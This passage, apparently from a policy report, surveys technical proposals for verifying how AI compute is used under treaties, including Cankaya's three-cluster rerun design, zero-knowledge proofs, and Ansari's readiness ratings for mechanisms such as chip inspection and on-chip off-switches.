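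*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, proposes examining the data inside the owner's facility so that the secrets don't have to be moved. There would be three small clusters with no outside connection, one trusted by the owner, one by the monitor and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data and repeat the same work, and a result would leave the room only if they agreed. Fast AI chips would do the heavy calculation, and a much simpler device would compare their answer with the one the owner had claimed. The chips would not be given the claimed answer, so a dishonest chip could not just copy it.

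The reason for this duplication comes from nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust. Cankaya reports that they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

The three clusters agree only if their results match exactly. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya has shown that a program can reproduce the original chip's rounding for a model with four billion parameters, if the owner records details such as the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. The program is slow, and leading models are far larger.

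The working paper's backup plan is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. One proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. A hundred of these chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the monitor could use the sampling formula to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.03 per cent of the declared requests were false. These proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' exact rounding.

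| Proposal | What it measures | Who controls the instruments | What researchers have demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Weights in the chips' memory, and reruns of training | The owner holds the chips, and both sides trust the cluster for reruns | An early rerun test, which others learned to fool |
| Cankaya and colleagues | All data entering and leaving a cluster | Each side has its own processors and can watch the other's | A software simulation |
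| Harack and colleagues | Network traffic or chip reports, and tests of the data behind them | Both sides inspect the hardware and secure a neutral data centre | Separate components, but no complete system |
| Cankaya | Network traffic, and reruns in the owner's building | The owner, the monitor and a third party each trust one cluster | Exact reruns of a small model |

Cankaya presents the working paper as a draft and invites experts to find its mistakes. The paper leaves open what to do when a rerun doesn't match the original result. The cause could be cheating, a software bug or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. If the monitor accepts every mismatch as a fault, cheats will have a ready excuse, but if it treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The two sides would need to measure how often equipment fails when nobody is cheating, then agree in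 advance on how to investigate mismatches.

### The tools that treaties need most

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 compares the maturity of 20 mechanisms with how much different kinds of agreement need them. A government regulating its own companies can already use cloud providers' records and have the providers refuse service to customers who break the rules. A treaty between rivals needs evidence that is reliable even when a chip's owner and its government are cheating together, and Ansari finds that most of the mechanisms needed for that are among the least mature. The table lists the mechanisms central to a treaty, along with a more speculative one that would mainly be used in treaties.

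| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now |
| Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Partly usable now, with a full system possible soon |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research |
| Proof of training, including Shavit's method | Needs research |
| A second processor that monitors the chip in a sealed enclosure | Needs research |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research |
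| Cryptographic approval of each large run by several governments | Speculative |

The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of published work, and secret government projects may be further ahead. The list also omits recording traffic at a cluster's boundary, and this may make the prospects look worse than they are, because much of the equipment needed is already sold for other purposes. Stock exchanges, for example, use similar devices to record trades.

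Physical inspection is the main exception to Ansari's finding. It needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The newer designs would reduce inspectors' work. Inspectors would still have to confirm that every cable passes through the recording device and that nobody has opened the chips, so the owner would have to let them in.
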